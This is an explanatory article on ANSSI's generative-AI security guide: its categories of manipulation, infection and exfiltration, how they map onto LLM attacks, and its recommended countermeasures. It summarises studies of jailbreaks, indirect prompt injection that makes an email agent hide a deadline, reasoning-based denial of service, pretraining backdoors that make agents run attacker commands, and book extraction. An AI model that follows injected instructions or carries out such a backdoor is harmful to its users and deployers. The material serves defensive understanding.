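# ANSSI's taxonomy of attacks on generative AI: manipulation, infection and exfiltration

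## What is ANSSI's three-way classification, and where does it come from?

In April 2024 ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, published a guide with 35 security recommendations for generative AI systems, which produce text, images or other content with a model trained on large amounts of data. In the guide, ANSSI sorted the attacks specific to these systems into three categories: manipulation, infection and exfiltration. It took the categories from the CNIL, the French data protection authority, which had published them two years earlier. The CNIL appears to have taken them from a private security company.

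### The guide and its scope

ANSSI (the Agence nationale de la sécurité des systèmes d'information) dates from 2009. It is a service of the Prime Minister and answers to the secretary general for defence and national security. Its *Rapport d’activité 2025* (2026) describes it as the national authority for cybersecurity and cyberdefence. Its guide, *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d’IA générative* (2024) (ANSSI-PA-102, version 1.0), is dated 29 April 2024. The English translation, *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024), has the same date, although ANSSI published it on 27 September.

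The intended readers are developers, administrators, IT managers, security managers and users, in both companies and public bodies. In the French text, ANSSI states that the recommendations "n'ont pas de caractère normatif" (are not binding) unless a regulation provides otherwise. That sentence is missing from the English version, where ANSSI offers the recommendations "as is" and asks readers to have their own administrators or security managers validate them first. ANSSI calls the English version a courtesy translation and treats the French text as the only reference wherever the two conflict.

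ANSSI wrote the guide for systems built on large language models (LLMs), such as the models behind ChatGPT, which generate text close to human language. It had four uses in mind: summarising documents, finding information or generating text from a collection of documents, written chatbots, and generating source code for programmers. Users may input images, sound or video, but the guide focuses on systems that output text, though ANSSI thinks most of its advice also applies to image and video generators. The guide leaves out data quality and model performance, which ANSSI regards as business questions. It also leaves out ethics, privacy, intellectual property, business secrecy and the protection of personal data, which ANSSI considers outside its expertise, and refers readers to other bodies, including the CNIL. The classification does, however, include the theft of user data as an attack.

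The guide is now more than two and a half years old, and ANSSI still relies on it. The agency's February 2026 threat report, *L'IA générative face aux attaques informatiques*, refers readers to it for advice on LLM-based systems. Campus Cyber, a French cybersecurity hub, has written a companion on putting the advice into practice, the *Guide d'implémentation des recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative* (2026). ANSSI has also published two further documents on particular kinds of system. *Sécuriser un système IA agentique* (30 October 2026) covers agents, which carry out tasks on their own. *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative à enrichissement contextuel (RAG)* (17 November 2026) covers retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents from a database at query time and gives them to the model with the user's question.

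### Model, system and lifecycle

In the guide, an AI model is a neural network together with its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. An AI system is the whole application around the model, including the software that runs it, the user interface, the databases and the logs. ANSSI's example architecture also has filters on the model's inputs and outputs, plugins that connect the system to other software, and a database for RAG. An attacker can therefore do damage without touching the model, for instance by taking over a plugin and inserting malicious code into an email that the system generates. ANSSI accordingly describes all three categories as attacks on an AI *system*.

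The life of a system has three phases. During training, developers produce a model from data they select. During deployment, they integrate it into an application and test it. In production, users query it through that application. The phases form a cycle because developers often retrain a model, usually repeating only the later steps of training, such as fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model to a task). An organisation may train its model in a public cloud and run it on its own machines, or it may buy a model someone else trained. Different people then have access at different times, so ANSSI wants security measures in each phase, whatever the environment.

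### Three categories and four requirements

ANSSI treats a generative AI system first as a standard business application that needs the same basic protection as any other. The three categories cover the threats it faces beyond those common to all business applications.

Manipulation attacks hijack the behaviour of a system in production with malicious queries, which can cause unexpected responses, dangerous actions or a denial of service (the system becomes unavailable to its users). Infection attacks contaminate a system during training, by altering the training data or by inserting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger later activates. Exfiltration attacks steal information about a system in production, such as the model's training data, the users' data or the model's parameters.

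ANSSI also sets four security requirements that these attacks can violate. Confidentiality means that sensitive data, such as training sets, user queries, parameters and internal documents, do not leak. Integrity means that the system's behaviour does not change unexpectedly. An attacker can violate it through the parameters, the training data, or the scripts and software libraries around the model. Availability means that the system keeps working at its normal performance. Traceability means that the organisation can explain what happened on the system and establish who was responsible, which helps investigators after an incident. ANSSI does not pair the requirements with the categories, and one category can affect more than one requirement. For example, a manipulation attack can violate integrity by changing a system's answers, or availability by putting the system out of service.

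All three categories presuppose an attacker, so they exclude hallucinations, the false statements that LLMs present confidently. In an undated note, *Cybersécurité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle*, ANSSI defines the cybersecurity of an AI system as the study of its vulnerabilities, and of the measures that remedy them, to guarantee confidentiality, integrity and availability in the face of an attacker. (This shorter list omits traceability.) ANSSI assigns wrong results and hallucinations to safety, the field concerned with whether a system functions reliably, because they involve no attacker.

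Safety failures and attacks can overlap, as ANSSI acknowledges with three examples. A system that labels documents by sensitivity may mislabel some of them, which then get too little protection. A coding assistant may write vulnerable code, and a system that turns plain-language requests into firewall rules may write rules that are too lax. Nobody attacked the AI in these cases, but an attacker may take advantage later, and ANSSI considers such failures only for that reason. Attackers already exploit one such failure. ANSSI's threat report of February 2026 describes "slopsquatting", a software supply chain attack that relies on hallucination: AI systems invent names of software packages that do not exist, and attackers publish malicious packages under those names.

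### The CNIL's table

ANSSI says in a footnote that it took the categories from the CNIL's taxonomy. LINC, the CNIL's digital innovation laboratory, produced the taxonomy. It was online by January 2022, when LINC's Félicien Vallet referred to it in a companion article on good practice, *AI System Security* (2022). In April 2022, LINC gathered the taxonomy, that article and another on risk analysis into a dossier, *Sécurité des systèmes d'IA* (2022).

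LINC classified attacks along two axes, the moment of the attack and its objective, and set out the result in a table:

| Moment of attack | Manipulation | Infection | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training phase | (none) | Poisoning; backdoors | Membership inference; model inversion; model extraction |
| Production phase | Evasion; reprogramming; denial of service | (none) | Membership inference; model inversion; model extraction |

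Most of these names come from research on machine learning. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input in a way that a person would hardly notice but that makes the system misread it. In a reprogramming attack, the attacker makes a system do a different task. LINC's example is an image classifier that researchers turned into a counter of white squares. Poisoning means corrupting the training data to make a system's decisions worse. LINC illustrates infection with Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that learned from the messages it received. Abusive Twitter users had it producing extremist messages in under ten hours. LINC's hypothetical example of a backdoor is a malware detector that an attacker has trained to pass any file containing a certain string of characters.

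The exfiltration attacks differ in what the attacker learns. Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training data. If the training data came only from Alzheimer's patients, knowing that a person's record was included reveals that they have the disease. Model inversion recovers data from the model's outputs, and model extraction recovers the workings of the model itself.

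The table simplifies LINC's text. It puts reprogramming in the production row, but LINC writes that it happens in both training and production. Exfiltration spans both rows, but LINC adds that such attacks are very rare during training.

LINC's dossier came out seven months before ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022, and its examples are from an earlier period. They include a panda that a classifier takes for a gibbon after researchers add invisible noise to the photograph, printed spectacles that defeat face recognition, and a doctored stop sign that a vision system reads as a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. LINC chose these cases because they are easy to grasp, and it notes that evasion works against any system based on machine learning. The principle also applies to text, but the table has no entry for prompt injection, the planting of instructions in material that an LLM reads,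 which became a central worry once people connected chatbots to web pages and email.

### An earlier source: Adversa

LINC's names for the three types of attack, and nearly all of its short descriptions, match those in *The Road to Secure and Trusted AI*, a report that the Israeli company Adversa AI first published on 21 April 2021. Adversa wrote that infection attacks "sabotage the quality of AI decisions" and make "stealth control" of the systems possible. LINC wrote in French that they "sabotent la qualité des décisions" and let attackers control AI systems covertly. Both then list the same three methods in the same order: contaminating training data, exploiting hidden triggers and distributing malicious models. Their descriptions of manipulation also match closely, and both say that attackers can reprogram AI systems in real time.

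LINC cites Adversa's report for a chart of the most attacked applications and for a comment on how common exfiltration is, but not for the categories. We can only infer from the wording that LINC borrowed them. Both could have drawn on an older text, but direct borrowing is the simpler explanation because LINC was already using Adversa's report. If so, LINC's own contribution was to arrange the categories by moment of attack and to include denial of service under manipulation, where Adversa names only evasion and reprogramming.

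Adversa also counted the attacks in each category. Manipulation made up 82.6%, infection 9.5% and exfiltration 7.8%. The count drew on 1,932 papers that researchers posted to a public repository between 2010 and 2019, so these are shares of attacks in research, not of incidents. They depend heavily on one popular subject, evasion, which alone accounts for 81.0%. Image classification is the target in 43.4% of cases, partly because, according to Adversa, images are easier to attack and make for convincing demonstrations. Adversa sells AI security and had a commercial interest in finding industry "terrifyingly unprepared", which is more reason to doubt that description than the counts.

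Adversa wrote that *interest* in exfiltration appeared to be low, and warned against concluding that the risk was unimportant. LINC cites the company for a different claim, that attackers seldom carry out such attacks at present. Adversa's count of papers cannot support that claim because it doesn't measure incidents.

### What ANSSI changed

ANSSI kept the three names and cut most of the rest, including the table and most of the attacks named in each category. The definitions now name only backdoors and denial of service, though the guide mentions poisoning elsewhere as a threat to integrity. This makes the scheme easier for an IT manager to remember but less helpful for classifying a particular attack.

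ANSSI also made two additions that suit LLM systems. It added "dangerous actions" as a possible result of manipulation. A fooled image classifier returns a wrong label, whereas an LLM with plugins may act on a business application. ANSSI also added user data to the things an attacker may steal. People type confidential material into chatbots, and in one of ANSSI's scenarios the attacker retrieves other users' queries. Adversa had listed "private AI inputs" among the things an attacker could steal, but LINC left them out of its description, so ANSSI restored something close to the original, knowingly or not.

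ANSSI also narrowed exfiltration. Its definition mentions only systems in production, while LINC allowed for exfiltration in both phases. Read literally, ANSSI's definition does not cover the theft of training data during training, although its note on AI cybersecurity does ask for sensitive data to be protected in that phase. LINC worked with two phases and ANSSI with three, but ANSSI did not adapt the categories to fit, and none of its definitions mentions deployment, the phase between training and production.

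ANSSI has not used the three names consistently since. *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), which ANSSI published in February 2025 and agencies from 18 other countries co-signed, sorts AI-specific attacks into poisoning, extraction and evasion. The French version, *Développer la confiance dans l’IA à travers une approche par les risques* (2025), lists the CNIL among the French contributors. A year later, ANSSI's threat report grouped attacks on LLMs by stage: training the model, integrating it, or querying it.

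## What counts as manipulation, infection or exfiltration, and where do they overlap?

To put an incident in one of ANSSI's categories, a reader needs to know how the attacks work on a language model. They often work differently there than on the photographs and road signs in LINC's examples.

### Manipulation

ANSSI defines a manipulation attack as one that works through malicious queries, and the guide's glossary defines a query as the text instruction a user sends to the system. Together, these definitions describe an attacker who types into the system like any other user.

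These attacks work because the developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents the system has fetched reach the LLM as one run of text, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell which parts to obey. An attacker can therefore word a query so that the model ignores its developer's rules, which is known as a jailbreak. According to ANSSI's February 2026 threat report, criminal forums were offering jailbreaks as a paid service by 2024. The report covers jailbreaks in its chapter on attackers who use AI rather than the one on attacks against AI systems, presumably because the user wants the model's help with some other crime.

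Indirect prompt injection exploits the same weakness, but the attacker puts instructions in an email, web page or code file that the system reads on someone else's behalf, rather than typing them into the system. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people tried this on 13 leading models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use software tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and a fake marketing message has to make the assistant mark an important deadline reminder as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model did the harmful thing and its final reply gave no sign of it.

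The participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues regard these figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker seldom knows that much but can send the same message to thousands of inboxes, so even a 0.5% success rate isn't very reassuring. The models date from late 2025, and rates for current ones may be quite different. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the competition up to August 2026.

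Manipulation can also put a system out of service. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are especially exposed. The provider's cost rises roughly in proportion to the combined length of the query, the reasoning and the answer, and a short query can trigger very long reasoning. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such queries on ten models, which produced six to seven times as many tokens (word fragments) as they did for ordinary questions. In a simulation, malicious queries made up 10% of the traffic but took up 64.3% of the computing time, roughly halving the service's capacity for everyone else. The simulation allowed responses of up to about 32,000 tokens, and a provider with a tighter limit would presumably lose less capacity.

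The user who sends the query may be innocent here too. *Chatter Attack* (2026) points out that a legitimate user's query can bring in a document or code repository containing text that provokes an overlong answer. The user then pays for the extra computation.

### Infection

An infection attack alters the training data or inserts a backdoor, and LINC distinguishes the two by the attacker's access. Someone who poisons data can only add to the training set or change it, while someone who inserts a backdoor has at least the model and its parameters, and can retrain it. Research on LLMs no longer keeps to this distinction, because poisoned data can also insert a backdoor. If enough training documents pair an unusual phrase with some behaviour, the model learns the pairing. It behaves normally without the phrase, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor.

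Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their percentage of the training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker controls some percentage of the data, which for a large model would be an impractical amount of text. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

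Anthropic's summary limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues also did not test whether such a backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested directly whether a backdoor survives clean post-training. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. In the largest model, it activated at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was ordinary text that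 the victim's own work supplies, and on 10.5% when the trigger was an odd string that the attacker had to plant in something the agent reads. Without a trigger the backdoor almost never activated, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests of ability.

In that experiment, 0.1% of the text is 100 million tokens, far more than the 420,000 tokens in the earlier study's 250 documents. But the largest model still showed some of the backdoor behaviour at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the earlier study's amount. Hu and colleagues also found that larger models were easier to infect, although 4 billion parameters is small compared with the leading models.

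### Exfiltration

The simplest way to steal an LLM's training data is through what ANSSI calls regurgitation, where the model generates text close to what it was trained on. ANSSI concludes that a model inherits the sensitivity of its training data. It adds that nobody can set access rights to that data for individual users, because of how neural networks are built.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, measured how much book text they could extract from commercial systems with safeguards against it. In August and September 2025 they gave four models the opening words of well-known books and asked for the continuation. If a model complied, they kept asking for more and compared the result with the book, counting only long passages that matched almost word for word. They recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude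 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1.

Those figures come from each model's best run, and the settings differed, so they can't be used to rank the models. Most of the other experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. Ahmed and colleagues also mainly chose books that an earlier study found another model had memorised heavily. Their experiment shows that safeguards on commercial systems can fail badly. It is much weaker evidence that a model would reproduce a confidential memo that appeared once in its training data, since models memorise text more readily when it is repeated many times.

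The other exfiltration attacks take more effort. Membership inference works because a model tends to be more confident about data it was trained on. According to LINC, the attacker trains a stand-in model on similar data and learns how its answers about records it was trained on differ from its answers about other records. The attacker then applies the same test to the real system, which gives only a probability that a record was in the training data.

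In model inversion, the attacker sends many inputs and reconstructs training data from the outputs, usually with detailed knowledge of the system. LINC uses the term interchangeably with data extraction, so its classification includes regurgitation under model inversion. One of its examples is a 2019 study in which Carlini and colleagues recovered credit card and social security numbers from a language model.

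In model extraction, the attacker queries a model and uses the queries and answers to build a close imitation of it. ANSSI's definition mentions the model's parameters, which this method does not always recover. An attacker who breaks into a server and copies the parameter file gets the original parameters without querying the model.

User data can also leak through retraining. According to ANSSI, the system stores queries and answers while it processes them, and some organisations later retrain the model on them. The model might then repeat to one user what another typed in confidence.

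### The attacks that ANSSI has recorded

According to its threat report, ANSSI knew of no incident of poisoned training data as of February 2026. The agency describes poisoning as a risk, citing the 250-document study. The lack of known incidents is weak evidence that poisoning is rare, because a good backdoor leaves no sign until someone triggers it.

The report is more definite about attacks around the model. Some open-source code-generating models are malicious or compromised, and can install a backdoor on a user's computer as soon as the user downloads them. Attackers can also exploit flaws in software that uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting LLMs to outside tools and data. Between 2022 and 2023, criminals used malware that collects passwords to steal more than 100,000 ChatGPT accounts, which they resold on forums. In 2023, Samsung employees disclosed sensitive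 information on semiconductor technology by entering it into ChatGPT.

Few of these cases fit the three categories. The stolen accounts exposed user data, so the result was exfiltration, but the malware ran on users' own computers and would have worked equally well against an email account. The Samsung leak had no attacker. The malicious download involves a backdoor in the victim's computer, whereas infection in ANSSI's sense corrupts the AI system.

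### Three definitions with different criteria

The categories fit some attacks poorly, partly because ANSSI defines them by different criteria. It defines manipulation by its means (malicious queries) and phase (production), infection by its phase (training) and target, and exfiltration mainly by the attacker's goal. An attack that uses a malicious query to steal data is therefore both manipulation and exfiltration. An attack that uses no malicious query, happens after training and steals nothing falls under none of the three.

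The book experiment shows how exfiltration and manipulation can overlap. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text on a plain request, which is exfiltration but arguably not manipulation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so Ahmed and colleagues had to jailbreak them, using 258 variants of the request for Claude and 5,179 for GPT-4.1. The goal and the book were the same in all four cases, so whether the exfiltration also involved manipulation depended only on whether the model refused the plain request.

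The guide also illustrates six attack scenarios, which ANSSI does not assign to categories. The right-hand column below is this reference's own interpretation, based on a literal reading of the definitions. Scenario 4 has two rows because it describes two different attacks.

| Scenario | What the attacker does | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poisons a data source used for training, so that a particular query later triggers a malicious action | Infection |
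| 2 | Enters the development environment and plants a backdoor, by altering the model's parameters or the configuration of another component | Infection for the parameters; doubtful for the configuration |
| 3 | Takes over an outside test service before deployment and sends a false or malicious result to the integration process | None |
| 4 (theft) | Uses an adversarial query to obtain training data or other users' queries | Manipulation and exfiltration |
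| 4 (disruption) | Sends malicious queries to cause a denial of service | Manipulation |
| 5 | Takes over an outside resource that the system consults and returns a malicious response, such as a link to a hostile website | None; closest to manipulation |
| 6 | Takes over a plugin and injects malicious commands when the system acts on a business application | None; closest to manipulation |

Only scenario 1 and the denial of service in scenario 4 clearly fit exactly one category. ANSSI's description of the theft combines exfiltration and manipulation. ANSSI describes an adversarial attack used to exfiltrate data, and it defines an adversarial attack as malicious requests that mislead the system or alter its operation, which is almost its definition of manipulation.

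Whether scenario 5 is manipulation depends on what counts as a query, because the user asks an innocent question and the malicious text comes from an outside source. If "query" covers anything that reaches the model as input, both scenario 5 and indirect prompt injection are manipulation. This contradicts ANSSI's glossary, but it is probably the better reading, because otherwise one of the main attacks on LLMs with access to email and the web has no category. The broader reading may still not cover scenario 6, where the attacker adds malicious code to an email that the system has generated, because the model may never process that code.

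Scenario 3 doesn't fit the definitions even when they are read generously. The attacker sends no query to the model, and nothing in the scenario requires altered training data or theft. The attack also happens before deployment is complete, in a phase that none of the definitions mentions. *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026), by the French AI association Hub France IA and Campus Cyber, describes ANSSI's three phases as too coarse for a detailed classification of attacks. It uses seven phases from the OECD instead, and counts testing as part of what ANSSI calls training. Even if testing is part of training, a false test result would not be an infection, because it misleads the organisation about the model without changing the model.

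### Documents planted in a RAG database

If an attacker slips documents into a RAG system's database after the model has finished training, the model's parameters don't change, so this isn't infection as ANSSI defines it. The users' queries are harmless, so it isn't manipulation on the strict reading either. But the effect resembles poisoning, since the documents stay in the database and can affect every user whose question retrieves them. ANSSI notes that such a database may draw on partners' sources as well as internal ones, which gives an attacker more places to plant documents.

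The category depends on what the documents contain. If they contain instructions for the model, the attack is indirect prompt injection, and manipulation is the natural category. If they contain only false statements, such as a wrong bank account number for a supplier, the model is working as intended on corrupted data. This is closer to infection, except for the phase in which it happens. Hub France IA observes that an attacker can corrupt a RAG knowledge base in operation as well as in training, when developers convert the documents into the vectors that the system searches.

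Retraining complicates the matter further, because production data becomes training data if an organisation later trains its model on the same documents or on its users' queries. The abusive messages sent to Microsoft's chatbot Tay were both queries and training data, and LINC classified the case as infection.

### A model that arrives with a backdoor

Many organisations never train a model themselves. ANSSI warns that an untrusted supplier can train a model to react unexpectedly to a particular query, and calls this a supply-chain risk. This counts as infection if "training phase" means the model's own training, whoever carried it out. But the attack took place before the buyer's project began, and the backdoor enters the buyer's organisation during deployment. Hub France IA avoids this ambiguity by listing pre-trained models with backdoors under poisoning, as a type of supply-chain attack.

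Evidence is mixed on whether a buyer can remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on its own clean data. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that clean training on human preferences switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean fine-tuning only cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% in one model and 49% in a smaller one, and reinforcement learning afterwards did not reduce it further. The two studies used different models, backdoors and training methods, so it is hard to say which result a buyer should expect, and relying on fine-tuning alone would be unwise.

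A single backdoor attack also falls into two categories. In the one Hu and colleagues tested, which is triggered by an odd string, the attacker has to poison the training data and then plant the string in something the agent reads in production. The first step is infection and the second looks like indirect prompt injection, but neither does harm without the other.

LINC had already described an attack of this kind in 2022, citing a 2017 study by Song and colleagues. In this attack, a malicious supplier of training code hides a backdoor in the training process and later uses the finished model to recover its training data. LINC placed the attack where exfiltration and poisoning overlap. In ANSSI's terms, it is an infection when the customer trains the model, and an exfiltration when the supplier recovers the data months later.

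## Which countermeasures does ANSSI recommend against each kind of attack?

ANSSI arranges its 35 recommendations by phase of the system's life, not by kind of attack. R1 to R17 apply throughout, R18 to R21 to training, R22 to R24 to deployment and R25 to R29 to production. The last six cover special cases: AI-written source code (R30 to R32), services open to the public (R33) and tools that another company runs (R34 and R35).

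The grouping below is therefore this report's own and lists only the main measures. R25 appears twice because ANSSI intends filters to stop both data leaks and queries that hijack the service.

| Kind of attack | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Manipulation | Filter inputs and outputs (R25); no automatic critical actions (R9); limit actions triggered by uncontrolled inputs (R27); control connections and isolate the system (R26, R28); keep a fallback without AI (R15) |
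| Infection | Assess libraries and data sources (R3, R4); use safe model formats (R6); separate the environments (R12); check the integrity of data and files (R19, R20); do not retrain in production (R21) |
| Exfiltration | Train only on data that users may see (R18); manage access rights (R8); dedicate GPUs (R16); address side channels (R17); restrict what responses contain (R25) |
| All three | Risk analysis (R2); security audits (R23); logging (R29) |

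Most of the others are ordinary IT security, such as dedicated accounts for administrators (R10), and would suit any business application.

### Manipulation

R25 recommends filtering both the model's inputs and its outputs. Input filters block malicious queries and queries with no business purpose. Output filters remove details of the model's parameters or training, and anything the organisation has defined as sensitive, such as project references. Campus Cyber also recommends that the filters look for series of malicious queries, unusual behaviour, and queries that are too long or too frequent. Limiting the length of queries does little against short queries that trigger very long reasoning. R25 also includes a limit on the length of responses, which helps against such queries only if it counts the reasoning as well as the visible answer.

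ANSSI treats filtering as one layer of defence among several, and other measures limit the damage a manipulated model can do. R9 forbids an AI system to carry out critical actions automatically, such as making bank transactions, publishing content, reconfiguring a network or creating privileged user accounts. The English version also lists actions with a "physical impact on humans", where the authoritative French text has "impact direct sur des personnes" (direct impact on people). The French wording is broader and could cover an automatic decision to refuse someone a benefit. ANSSI justifies R9 mainly by the unpredictability of LLMs and their hallucinations, so human approval is meant to catch the model's own errors as well as attacks.

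R27 is stricter for systems that read outside material, such as emails or web pages. ANSSI recommends limiting or even prohibiting automatic actions by these systems, whether or not those actions are critical. This is the guide's main countermeasure against indirect prompt injection. Campus Cyber advises organisations to have a person approve each such action, depending on the risk, and to restrict the service account, which the AI system uses to log in to other software.

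R26 and R28 matter most once an attacker has gained access. Under R26, the organisation documents and approves every connection between the AI system and other applications, encrypts the traffic and checks that the system is authorised to use each resource. R28 puts the system in its own technical zone, so that an attacker who takes it over can't easily reach other systems. In its February 2026 threat report, ANSSI warned that without strict isolation a compromised AI system could endanger the data it processes and the systems connected to it.

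Under R15, staff can keep working without the system if an attack puts it out of service. Campus Cyber recommends rehearsing outages and planning how to switch the model off.

### How well do filters hold?

Developers usually test a defence on a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their attacks succeeded against most of these defences more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most had found success rates near zero. The defences used a range of techniques, not only filters. The researchers used considerable resources, so their results show what a determined attacker can do, and a typical attacker may achieve much less.

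Repeated attempts also matter when testing defences. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, describes a benchmark in which an LLM plays the attacker in 21 scenarios, reads the defender's replies and changes its approach each round. The attacker succeeds 0–1% of the time if only its first message counts, so a test that stopped there would make almost any defender look safe. According to Security Affairs' *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*, the measures from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which include filtering, make attacks harder but do not guarantee immunity.

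This is a good reason to rely more on R9 and R27 than on R25. An attacker can keep rewording malicious text to get past a filter, but a rule that a person must approve every email leaving the company applies whatever the wording.

Researchers have built several systems on this principle, in which fixed rules outside the model decide what an agent may do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) says that developers of several such systems report almost no successful attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark. Those figures deserve some caution, because the 12 defences also looked strong on standard tests. Limits on actions also do not prevent harm from the text itself, such as a summary that leaves out an urgent deadline.

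### Infection

In R3 and R4, ANSSI recommends that the organisation list the outside libraries and data sources it uses and decide how far to trust each. Campus Cyber suggests keeping the list of libraries as a bill of materials for AI, an inventory of components and their versions. ANSSI co-led an international publication on such inventories in May 2026, according to its web page *Artificial intelligence (AI)*.

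In R6, ANSSI wants organisations to ban model file formats, such as pickle, that can run code when someone loads the file. It prefers formats such as safetensors, which keep the parameters separate from executable code. This helps against downloaded models that install a backdoor on the user's computer, but a backdoor in the parameters would survive in any format.

Under R12, training, deployment and production each get their own network, servers, storage and accounts, so that someone who breaks into one environment can't easily reach the next. But all the contributors to Campus Cyber's guide reported difficulty getting access to GPUs, the processors that run AI models, and found separate hardware for each environment too expensive. They also struggled to separate storage physically. The working group included people from BNP Paribas, EDF and Airbus, so smaller organisations are unlikely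 to find it easier.

As a fallback, Campus Cyber proposes separating storage logically or using differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to a dataset to keep the data confidential. Differential privacy is not a real substitute against infection, because it is designed to prevent leaks and does not keep an intruder away from the training data.

Under R21, organisations should not retrain a model in production. ANSSI also advises against models that learn continuously from their inputs, a practice that Microsoft's Tay showed to be dangerous. It prefers retraining on data that developers have selected and tested, for example once a month or when performance drops. Campus Cyber adds that a person should always check the retrained model before it goes into production.

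R19 and R20 protect the training data and the system's files, and ANSSI suggests checking the data with a signature or a hash. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. It changes if someone alters the file, so comparing hashes before training reveals tampering. But the check only detects changes made after the hash was first computed, so it misses poisoned web pages that an attacker published before developers collected them.

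The US agency CISA, the NSA, the FBI and foreign partners addressed this problem in joint guidance, which CISA announced in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). They call it "frontrunning poisoning", according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025). Their advice on outside data includes checking its provenance, authenticating its source and screening it for malicious material. R4 is ANSSI's nearest equivalent. However, Campus Cyber warns that the origin of outside data can be very hard to establish, and the experiment by Souly and colleagues suggests that screening may have to find a few hundred malicious documents in an enormous training set.

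ANSSI suggests auditing models trained by someone else or keeping them out of critical applications. Keeping them out is more dependable, because an audit can easily miss a backdoor.

### Exfiltration

ANSSI makes the pessimistic assumption that anyone who can query a trained model may be able to recover its training data. It therefore recommends (R18) that organisations train a model only on data that the model's users may see. The French text refers to users' "besoin d'en connaître" (need to know), the principle that people see only what their work requires. The English version has "access rights", which is looser, since many employees can open files they have no need to read. ANSSI accepts that anonymised or synthetic data can reduce the risk, but warns that attackers can sometimes recover the original information, for instance by combining several datasets.

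In R8, ANSSI recommends that the organisation decide early which data to use for training and which to keep in a database that the system consults. Confidential documents usually belong in the database, where they can keep their access rights. The organisation has to reconsider this choice at every retraining, especially if it wants to use employees' queries. Campus Cyber also suggests training two smaller models, one on sensitive data and one on public data, and giving each user the appropriate one, though smaller models may perform worse.

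ANSSI also wants responses kept as simple as possible, without prediction scores, which show how confident the model is and so make membership inference easier. R25's limit on response length reduces how much a single answer can leak, but it would not have stopped Ahmed and colleagues, who extracted books by asking for one continuation after another. Campus Cyber's advice to look at series of queries is useful against this kind of extraction.

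R16 and R17 address leaks through hardware and network traffic. R16 advises against sharing GPUs with other business applications because they may process sensitive data, although AI models of equal sensitivity may share them. R17 covers side channels, where an attacker learns information from timing or power consumption rather than from the model's answers. ANSSI gives the example of an attacker reconstructing a response. When a service sends its answer one token at a time, the size of each encrypted piece can reveal the token's length, which helps an eavesdropper guess the text. Campus Cyber recommends sending tokens in groups and padding responses to a random length, but it describes the measures for R17 as complex and costly. Most organisations should probably get R18 and R8 right first, because a mistake there exposes data to every user of the system.

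### Measures that serve against all three

In R2, ANSSI calls for a risk analysis before training, while the organisation can still choose the training data. The organisation should map everything connected to the model, decide who is responsible for each phase, and consider the possible consequences of a wrong or malicious answer.

In R23, ANSSI recommends auditing the system before it goes into production. The audits can include ordinary penetration tests, automated attacks on the model and manual tests by specialists. The manual tests look especially valuable given the evidence on filters, since a human auditor can adapt to the defences.

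In R29, ANSSI recommends logging users' queries, how each query is processed, calls to plugins and databases, what the output filters do, and the responses. ANSSI insists on distinguishing what the user typed from what the model received. In an indirect prompt injection, only what the model received contains the attack, so a log of users' queries alone would not reveal it. The logs may hold confidential queries, which makes them worth stealing, so ANSSI asks organisations to secure them and follow the CNIL's rules on how long to keep them.

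Some of the special cases cover problems outside the three categories. R34 forbids employees from entering sensitive data into public AI tools, as Samsung's employees did. Campus Cyber recommends blocking such tools and offering a similar model in-house. R30 includes checking that the libraries named in AI-written code are harmless, which helps defend against slopsquatting.

### An example: a company assistant

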